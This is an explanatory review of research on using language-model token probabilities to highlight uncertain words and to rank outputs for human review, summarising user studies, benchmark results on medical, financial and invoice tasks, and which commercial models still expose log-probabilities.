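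The second experiment tested colours with 120 other people. They all used a tool built on GPT-3, because GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities. The tool coloured only the measurements in its answers. It marked a number red if its probability was 50% or less, and in one version it marked the other numbers green. For a figure such as 47.2, it used the probability of "47" and ignored the decimal part.

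The probabilities were real, but the researchers controlled when errors were likely. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third and last task. Its answer to that query was often wrong and marked red, while its other answers, including any later ones in the same task, were mostly right and had high probabilities.

In that task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the better vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. Both improvements over plain text were statistically significant. The colours made no clear difference in the first two tasks, where nearly everyone chose correctly.

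The improvement came mostly from people asking follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues found that, among participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third, where it was often wrong. Without colours, 2 of 19 did so in each task.

The experiment is good evidence that marking a number in red can prompt people to check it. But checking was unusually rewarding here, because most errors were marked, there were few false alarms, and a second query would return the right figures. In ordinary use, a model that gets a fact wrong may repeat the mistake when asked again.

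Token probabilities were also well suited to detecting this error. The vehicle had two real cargo measurements, so the model may have split its probability between them, as a speech recogniser might between "fifteen" and "fifty". Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw the colours chose the wrong vehicle.

### Deciding what to check in a long answer

Few readers will check every fact in an answer of several hundred words. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people decide which ones to check. In the experiment, 18 participants each reviewed two long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could make only five checks per answer, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

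For one answer, participants saw a label on every sentence indicating low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, which marks specific phrases, ranks them by how much they need checking, explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check. Both displays used a score from a small classifier that Mei and colleagues had trained on phrase length and token signals, such as the highest token uncertainty in the phrase.

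| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct text (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

U-Lens significantly reduced wasted checks and total time, but the difference in correct judgements was not significant. Participants also found the work less demanding with U-Lens. Every participant saw some kind of mark on both answers, so the experiment shows that ranked and explained marks are more efficient than sentence labels, but it did not test whether either is better than plain text.

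The token signals alone probably cannot explain why 97% of the checks that people made with U-Lens in the experiment landed on an error. On separate test answers, the classifier had an AUC of 0.726 for all marked units and 0.650 for whole sentences. There were about 47 marked units per answer, and 19% of them contained errors. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about half of the five most suspicious units in an answer would be wrong.

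Some of the difference may come from the choice of answers, since Mei and colleagues excluded those with very few or very many errors. The explanations could also have helped. One participant found it useful to learn that the model might have confused two locations, which gives a reader something specific to look up. U-Lens also marks possible contradictions within the text, which it finds with a language model instead of the classifier.

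### Trust and ease of checking without a count of errors

Some studies measure people's opinions of highlights but not the errors they find. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 IBM employees in total. Participants saw a question, an answer with deliberate errors and a source text that they were to treat as true. They rated several ways of showing how well each part of the answer agreed with the source.

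In the first experiment, the researchers set the scores by hand. In the second, software scored each word or phrase by its similarity to the matching part of a correct answer. Neither set of scores came from token probabilities, and the marks relied on knowledge of the right answer that an interface would not normally have.

People most preferred a design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. The table compares its ratings, from 1 to 7, with those for plain text.

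| | Plain text | Every phrase coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.31 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 5.03 |

Trust rose significantly in both experiments. Ease of checking rose significantly only in the first, although the paper's abstract reports the benefit without mentioning this. Colouring every word separately made checking seem easier in the first experiment and harder in the second. Do and colleagues think the number of marks may explain this, since the answer in the first experiment had 10 marked terms and the two in the second had 17 and 39.

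The participants did not have to find errors, so their ratings cannot show whether colours would have helped them find more. Higher trust is also hard to interpret, since about half of the first answer was wrong. Participants may have valued a system that disclosed its errors, or they may have become less careful.

Do and colleagues favour the more positive explanation. People who had at first rated the answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours, and everyone else trusted it more. But the group whose trust fell had only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. People who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a more average one the next, even if nothing has changed. Everyone saw the plain version first, so the experiments cannot separate that tendency from the effect of the colours.

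### Why the results differ

The experiments used different signals and set very different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement.

| Task | Basis of the marks | How much was wrong | Way to check | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Token probability | All three programs | Run tests | None detected |
| Correct code | Other programmers' edits | All three programs | Run tests | None detected, but faster than with probability marks |
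| Answer medical questions | Token probability | Half of the answers | Links and web search | None detected |
| Choose a car | Token probability of measurements | Mostly the first answer in the last of three tasks | Ask the tool again | 26% correct without marks, 53–58% with them |
| Review a long answer | Classifier trained on token signals, plus a search for contradictions | Several errors per answer | Wikipedia or a language model | None detected compared with sentence labels |
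| Rate coloured answers | Agreement with a source or correct answer | About half of the answer in the first experiment | Source text alongside | Not measured |

The car experiment used the same kind of signal as the medical and coding experiments, where probability marks did not improve accuracy. But in the car task, each mark was on a number needed for the decision, and participants could check it with one more query. In the medical task, the whole claim about spironolactone was false, so looking up one shaded word might not settle the question. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident but got only half of the answers right.

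The results also depend on the share of wrong answers. A general increase in trust does as much harm as good when half of the answers are wrong, but it can look like an improvement when few are. Every program in the coding exercises had a bug, so those experiments could not measure how much time people would waste on marks in code that already works. The models were small or several generations old, so their errors may be easier to spot than those of current systems.

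### The case for a few accurate marks

In the coding experiment, marking the right tokens saved time compared with the same amount of marking in less useful places. Programmers ignored probability marks when there seemed to be too many. One said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it", and some people in the medical experiment called the word shading "visual noise". In the car experiment, the red measurements were few and accurate, and people acted on them.

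None of these experiments varied the number of marks and their accuracy separately. The two coding displays marked the same amount of text overall, but the edit-based marks were concentrated in the Ruby exercise, with only one in the base 7 exercise. Programmers may have benefited in the base 7 exercise from having a single mark as well as from its position.

Accuracy may not be enough either. Most translators did not find highlights based on other professionals' edits useful, and fairly accurate percentages did not help people answer medical questions. The IBM employees preferred colour on every phrase, including the correct ones, so readers do not always want fewer marks. In the car experiment, adding green marks to the red ones made no clear difference.

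### The case that marks reassure readers about unmarked text

Several participants assumed that unmarked text was correct. "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," one programmer told Vasconcelos and colleagues. A U-Lens user said of errors in unmarked sentences, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". This assumption is unsafe because the marks miss many errors.

The rise in agreement with wrong medical answers fits this explanation, since a wrong answer may look correct when the display leaves most of it unshaded. But Villavicencio and colleagues did not report whether people relied on the unshaded words, and showing technical detail might increase agreement for other reasons.

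*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of discouraging people from relying too much on a language model, including highlights on uncertain tokens. Ideally, people would gain less confidence from the model's advice when they relied on it too much than when they relied on it appropriately, but this happened only with a written disclaimer.

Some evidence points the other way. Programmers apparently changed unmarked tokens just as often when edit-based marks were visible elsewhere. Thirteen of the 18 U-Lens users said it had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. One said they made an extra effort to check whether the tool had missed anything when they weren't in a hurry.

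None of these experiments reported a direct test for prose, which would compare how often people catch the same unmarked errors with and without marks elsewhere in the text. The car experiment could not have detected much harm from reassurance, because the researchers had arranged for the errors to have low probabilities. A wrong number marked green might have made people less likely to ask again.

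In the car results, red marks raised the share of people who chose correctly by about 30 percentage points. Suppose they would do the same for any marked error, but a tool marks only 30% of errors, the share that token probability identified in long factual answers when it also flagged 10% of correct entities. The marks would then do more harm than good if the reassurance of seeing no mark lowered success on the unmarked errors by more than 0.3 × 30 / 0.7, or about 13 points.

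Only 26% of people chose correctly without marks, so reassurance from seeing no mark could lower success by at most 26 points. If the tool marked half of the errors, that loss could not cancel the benefit. In the dictation experiment, people found 81% of errors without marks, so they had less to gain from marks and more to lose from reading the unmarked words less carefully.

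## Using probabilities to choose which outputs people review

Highlights help only if someone is already reading the text. A company that labels a million product descriptions or extracts data from thousands of invoices can't read all the results, but it can use the same probabilities to choose which ones a person checks. Software gives each output a single score, ranks the outputs, and sends the lowest-scoring ones to reviewers.

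If people review only some outputs, every error in the others remains, whereas someone reading a paragraph with suspect words marked may still notice an unmarked error. But the score doesn't have to locate errors, because the reviewer checks the whole output. Speech recognisers' confidence scores are also better at ranking whole transcripts than at identifying wrong words.

### Turning token scores into one score

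The three rules for combining token probabilities into a word score also work for a whole output of *T* tokens:

$$S_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t,\qquad S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t,\qquad S_{\text{min}}=\min_t \log p_t$$

Extra tokens can only lower the sum of log probabilities, so long outputs look suspicious. The mean removes that effect, but one doubtful token then counts for less in a longer output. The minimum still reflects that token fully, but long outputs have more chances to contain one. If 2% of correct tokens have a probability below 0.5, and they occur independently, 18% of correct ten-token outputs and 87% of correct hundred-token outputs contain at least one.

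In this invented example, each rule would send a different output to the reviewer first. The scores are converted back to probabilities, and the lowest in each column is in bold.

| Output | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category label: one token at 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Invoice number: one token at 0.40, nine at 1 | 0.40 | 0.91 | **0.40** |
| Product description: 60 tokens at 0.98 | **0.30** | 0.98 | 0.98 |

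*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that averaging over tokens can replace one length bias with another. Averaging can also remove a useful signal, since length itself may help identify errors. In *TokUR* (2025), averaging lowered the AUC of log-likelihood for detecting wrong solutions on three sets of mathematics problems, apparently because longer solutions were more often wrong.

An unusual but correct word can also lower an output's average token probability, as *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes one remedy, a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the output's meaning more.

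If the answer must be one of a few labels, software can use the probability of the label itself. Let *V<sub>k</sub>* be the set of tokens that express label *k*, and *s* the model's raw scores at the position of the answer:

$$P(k)=\frac{\sum_{v\in V_k}\exp(s[v])}{\sum_j\sum_{v\in V_j}\exp(s[v])}$$

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) uses this formula when asking a model whether its own answer is true, adding up the probabilities of the differently capitalised forms of each word, "True" and "False". The score has no length bias, and splitting probability between spellings does not lower it. However, it can hide a bad set of labels. If a model gives 0.08 to "complaint", 0.02 to "praise" and the rest to words that are not on the list, rescaling gives "complaint" a fairly high score of 0.8.

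### How much error remains after review

Suppose software extracts 1,000 fields from a batch of invoices and 50 are wrong. Reviewers check the 100 lowest-scoring fields and find 30 errors. The other 20 are among the 900 unchecked fields, so 2.2% of the unchecked fields are wrong. Checking 100 fields at random would have found about 5 errors and left about 5% of the unchecked fields wrong.

Plotting the remaining error rate against the share reviewed shows what extra review would achieve. The next table extends the example.

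| Fields reviewed | Errors found | Errors left | Error rate among unseen fields | Share of newly added fields that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | – |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 3.2% | 40% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 200 | 39 | 11 | 1.4% | 9% |
| 400 | 46 | 4 | 0.7% | 3.5% |

With an initial error rate *e*, a share *b* of outputs reviewed and a share *r* of errors caught, the error rate among unseen outputs is

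$$\frac{e\,(1-r)}{1-b}$$

If the score carries no information, *r* equals *b* and the rate stays at *e* however much people review. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they correct only 80% of those errors, 6 of the 30 in the example also remain.

As with highlights, calibration helps a company set a threshold in advance, but it makes no difference when the review budget is fixed.

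*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs for review not only by their probability of error, but also by how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it, and what the check costs. For example, a 5% chance of error in a £50,000 payment deserves more attention than a 30% chance of error in a fax number. In the paper's benchmark, however, ranking by probability of error alone reduced exposure to wrong answers almost as much as the fuller ranking when people reviewed 20% of outputs. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

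### Short medical answers

The strongest results come from multiple-choice questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The probability of the answer's letter separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the confidence that the model stated when asked.

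For each model, the researchers found the probability threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. The following results are inferred from the published rates and assume that people reviewed every answer below that threshold.

| Model | Answers wrong | Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Wrong among unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 28% | 87% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | about 22% | 46% | 90% | 4% |
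| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 46% | 63% | 27% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 44% | 70% | 88% | 18% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the same questions were used to set the thresholds and to test them. The best threshold for GPT-4o rounded to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 0.99 would go to a reviewer. A cut-off of 0.9, though it sounds strict, would have let all of those answers through without review.

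Scoring the entire response lowered the AUC for Llama 3.1-70B from 0.84 to 0.77. Each response was a set sentence containing the answer letter and a confidence rating, and the other tokens had little to do with medicine.

### Numbers from financial filings

Wang tested a harder kind of short answer. Three open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters read excerpts from company filings, reasoned in writing, and calculated a number such as a growth rate. A trained classifier then combined three log-probability scores with the model's judgement of whether its answer was true. The table shows the share of errors the classifier would have caught, depending on how many answers people review. It covers half of the questions, about 3,050 per model.

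| Model | Answers wrong | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 30% reviewed | Confident errors caught, 20% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 22% | 38% | 51% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 21% | 38% | 53% | 22% |

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. When 30% of answers are wrong, reviewing 20% of answers can catch at most two-thirds of the errors, even with a perfect ranking. Using the scores to choose which answers to review caught 38%, which leaves about 23% of Qwen's unreviewed answers wrong.

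The results for confident errors, in the last column, are more worrying. Wang called an answer confident if the model gave the same result in all eight further attempts. Reviewing 20% of answers at random would catch about 20% of these errors, so the scores were little better than chance for two models and worse than chance for Llama. Choosing answers by score led reviewers to answers that already looked doubtful and away from mistakes that the model made consistently.

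A probe on the models' activations caught 26–40% of confident errors with the same budget. For Qwen and Gemma, it also caught more errors overall (45% and 44%), but for Llama the total was still 38%. Training the probe on one set of financial questions and using it on another lowered its AUC by 0.07–0.16, which usually made it worse than the output scores it was meant to improve on.

### Fields from invoices and receipts

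*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested several confidence scores on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices, about a quarter of which were wrong. The mean log-probability had an AUC of only 0.705 for separating correct fields from wrong ones, compared with 0.692 for asking the model for its confidence and 0.744 for checking agreement among five answers. Token probabilities should suit a copying task like this, but the model may be reading a bad scan.

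Much of that weakness seems to come from averaging. A classifier trained on the minimum, spread and other statistics of the log-probabilities and entropies from two differently worded extractions reached 0.880. Another, trained on the text-recognition software's confidence and how well the extracted value matched the text on the page, reached 0.896, but the test set is too small for that difference to mean much. Combining all of these signals gave 0.928. Kumar explains that a model can copy badly recognised text with high probability because its input contains those same wrong characters.

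The paper also reports 99.1% accuracy when software accepts 80% of fields without human review, which is impossible for this test set. Only 73.4% of the fields were right, so accuracy among the accepted 80% could be at most 92%.

Companies often want a promise that no more than, say, 10% of the accepted fields are wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, examined how to keep such a promise for 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. The scores came from the model's stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers and matches to the receipt's text, without token probabilities. The usual method takes labelled fields and finds the lowest threshold at which

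$$\frac{1+\text{errors among accepted fields}}{1+\text{accepted fields}}\le 0.10$$

For example, 9 errors among 99 accepted fields would just pass. The calculation treats fields as independent, but one badly printed receipt can cause errors in many fields. Gurram estimates that this clustering roughly halves the evidence the labelled fields provide. Developers can make the calculation even less reliable by training the score and choosing its threshold on the same fields. Software that did this accepted 42% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong.

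Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered the average error rate to 9.6%, with 32% of fields accepted. Reviewers would have to check the other 68%, which contained about 94% of the errors. The error rate still exceeded 10% in nearly half of the random splits of the data. Under a stricter guarantee that allowed for clustering, only 6% of fields were accepted.

The receipts were a hard test, since the automatic grading counted 51% of all fields as wrong, but that grading was too severe. Three people checked a sample of the accepted fields and put the error rate at 1.3%. The system was therefore safer than its statistics indicated, but it sent people many fields that they did not need to review.

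### Labels for large datasets

*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a direct version of the method for labelling. The model answers with a single number that stands for a category. If the probability of that number is below a threshold, the item goes to a human annotator. Answering without reasoning first makes the probability easy to read, and in that study it also made the labels more accurate.

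*ACT as Human* (2025) uses a second model to estimate the chance that each label is wrong. It then samples items according to that estimate, rather than taking only the most suspicious ones, until it reaches the number people can review. Some random selection is useful in any such system, because reviewing only the top-ranked items can't show which errors the ranking missed. In the invoice example, randomly checking 200 of the 900 unseen fields would find 4 or 5 errors on average and give a rough estimate of how many remain.

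Researchers who use a model's labels to calculate statistics may not need to correct every item. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares keeping the model's probability for every category with keeping only its chosen label. When people had checked a limited number of items, the probabilities could make regression estimates more precise. A text scored 0.55 for hate speech and one scored 0.99 get the same label, but the difference between their scores helps predict how human coders will judge them.

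### Why essays and agents are harder to rank

There are few ways to word a category, letter or field, and a reviewer can check one in seconds. Both advantages shrink as outputs get longer.

When people review essays, it makes more sense to rank individual claims than whole essays. Suppose an essay makes 40 factual claims, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong. About 70% of such essays would contain an error. Even a perfect ranking of essays would spare reviewers only the other 30%, and they would still have to find the wrong claims in each essay they read.

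Probabilities are harder to use for choosing what to review when an AI agent edits files, searches the web and sends messages. Its output includes hundreds of routine commands, and a low probability may only mean that it could reasonably have opened either of two files first. If the agent misunderstands the task at the start, its later steps may all have high probabilities because they follow from the mistake. It may also send a message before a reviewer sees the score. These points are inferences from how token probabilities work, because the studies above tested only short answers.

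### Which models still provide log-probabilities

Token probabilities have become harder to get from the most capable commercial models. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers can request them only with reasoning effort set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have but GPT-6.1 Sol lacks. Developers who want probabilities from the GPT-6 family therefore have to use a weaker model with reasoning turned off.

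Models that officially support log-probabilities don't always return them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but some requests for alternative tokens failed with server errors. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got an empty list whenever the model had to follow a fixed output format, which data extraction usually requires.

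Google also seems to have stopped providing log-probabilities in its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. Someone replied that this was intended for all 3.x models, though a forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave Anthropic's Claude out of their 2024 tests because it did not provide log-probabilities, and Gurram's 2026 tests of Claude used other signals.

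Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read its probabilities. Users of closed models can instead ask the model to state its confidence, and these stated confidences may have become more useful. Claude Sonnet 5's had an AUC of 0.845 on Gurram's receipts, well above the figures for older models on invoices and medical questions, but the tasks differ too much to show how much of that gain is due to the model.

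### What products offer

Transcription services still commonly provide scores. All nine recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested gave one for each word. OpenAI's *Create transcription* page lists token log-probabilities as available for gpt-4o-transcribe and its smaller version, but not for the version that separates speakers. OpenAI will shut down all three on February 26, 2027. One suggested replacement is gpt-transcribe, and the *Transcriptions* reference for that model still includes an optional log-probability field. Developers should check that the new model fills this field before moving a review tool to it.

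These services send numbers to another program, such as a transcript editor. The company that builds the editor sets the threshold for marking a word and decides whether the user sees a red underline, a shade of grey or nothing. Two editors built on the same recogniser can therefore mark different words.

Box, which stores and processes companies' files, can also return a confidence score with each field that its AI extracts from documents. It suggests that customers trust fields with high scores, check those with low scores and experiment with the threshold. This advice doesn't establish how many wrong fields get high scores, so each customer would have to find out by checking a sample of accepted fields.

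No published field study appears to have counted the errors that a system of this kind lets through unread in everyday work. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) comes fairly close, studying a working e-commerce operation in which software decides whether a model should label an item at once, reason about it first or leave it to a person. But it treats human labels as correct, while acknowledging that people can be inconsistent, especially where the rules are subjective. The medical and financial studies measured the share of errors caught on benchmarks with known answers, where no reviewer had to recognise a mistake.
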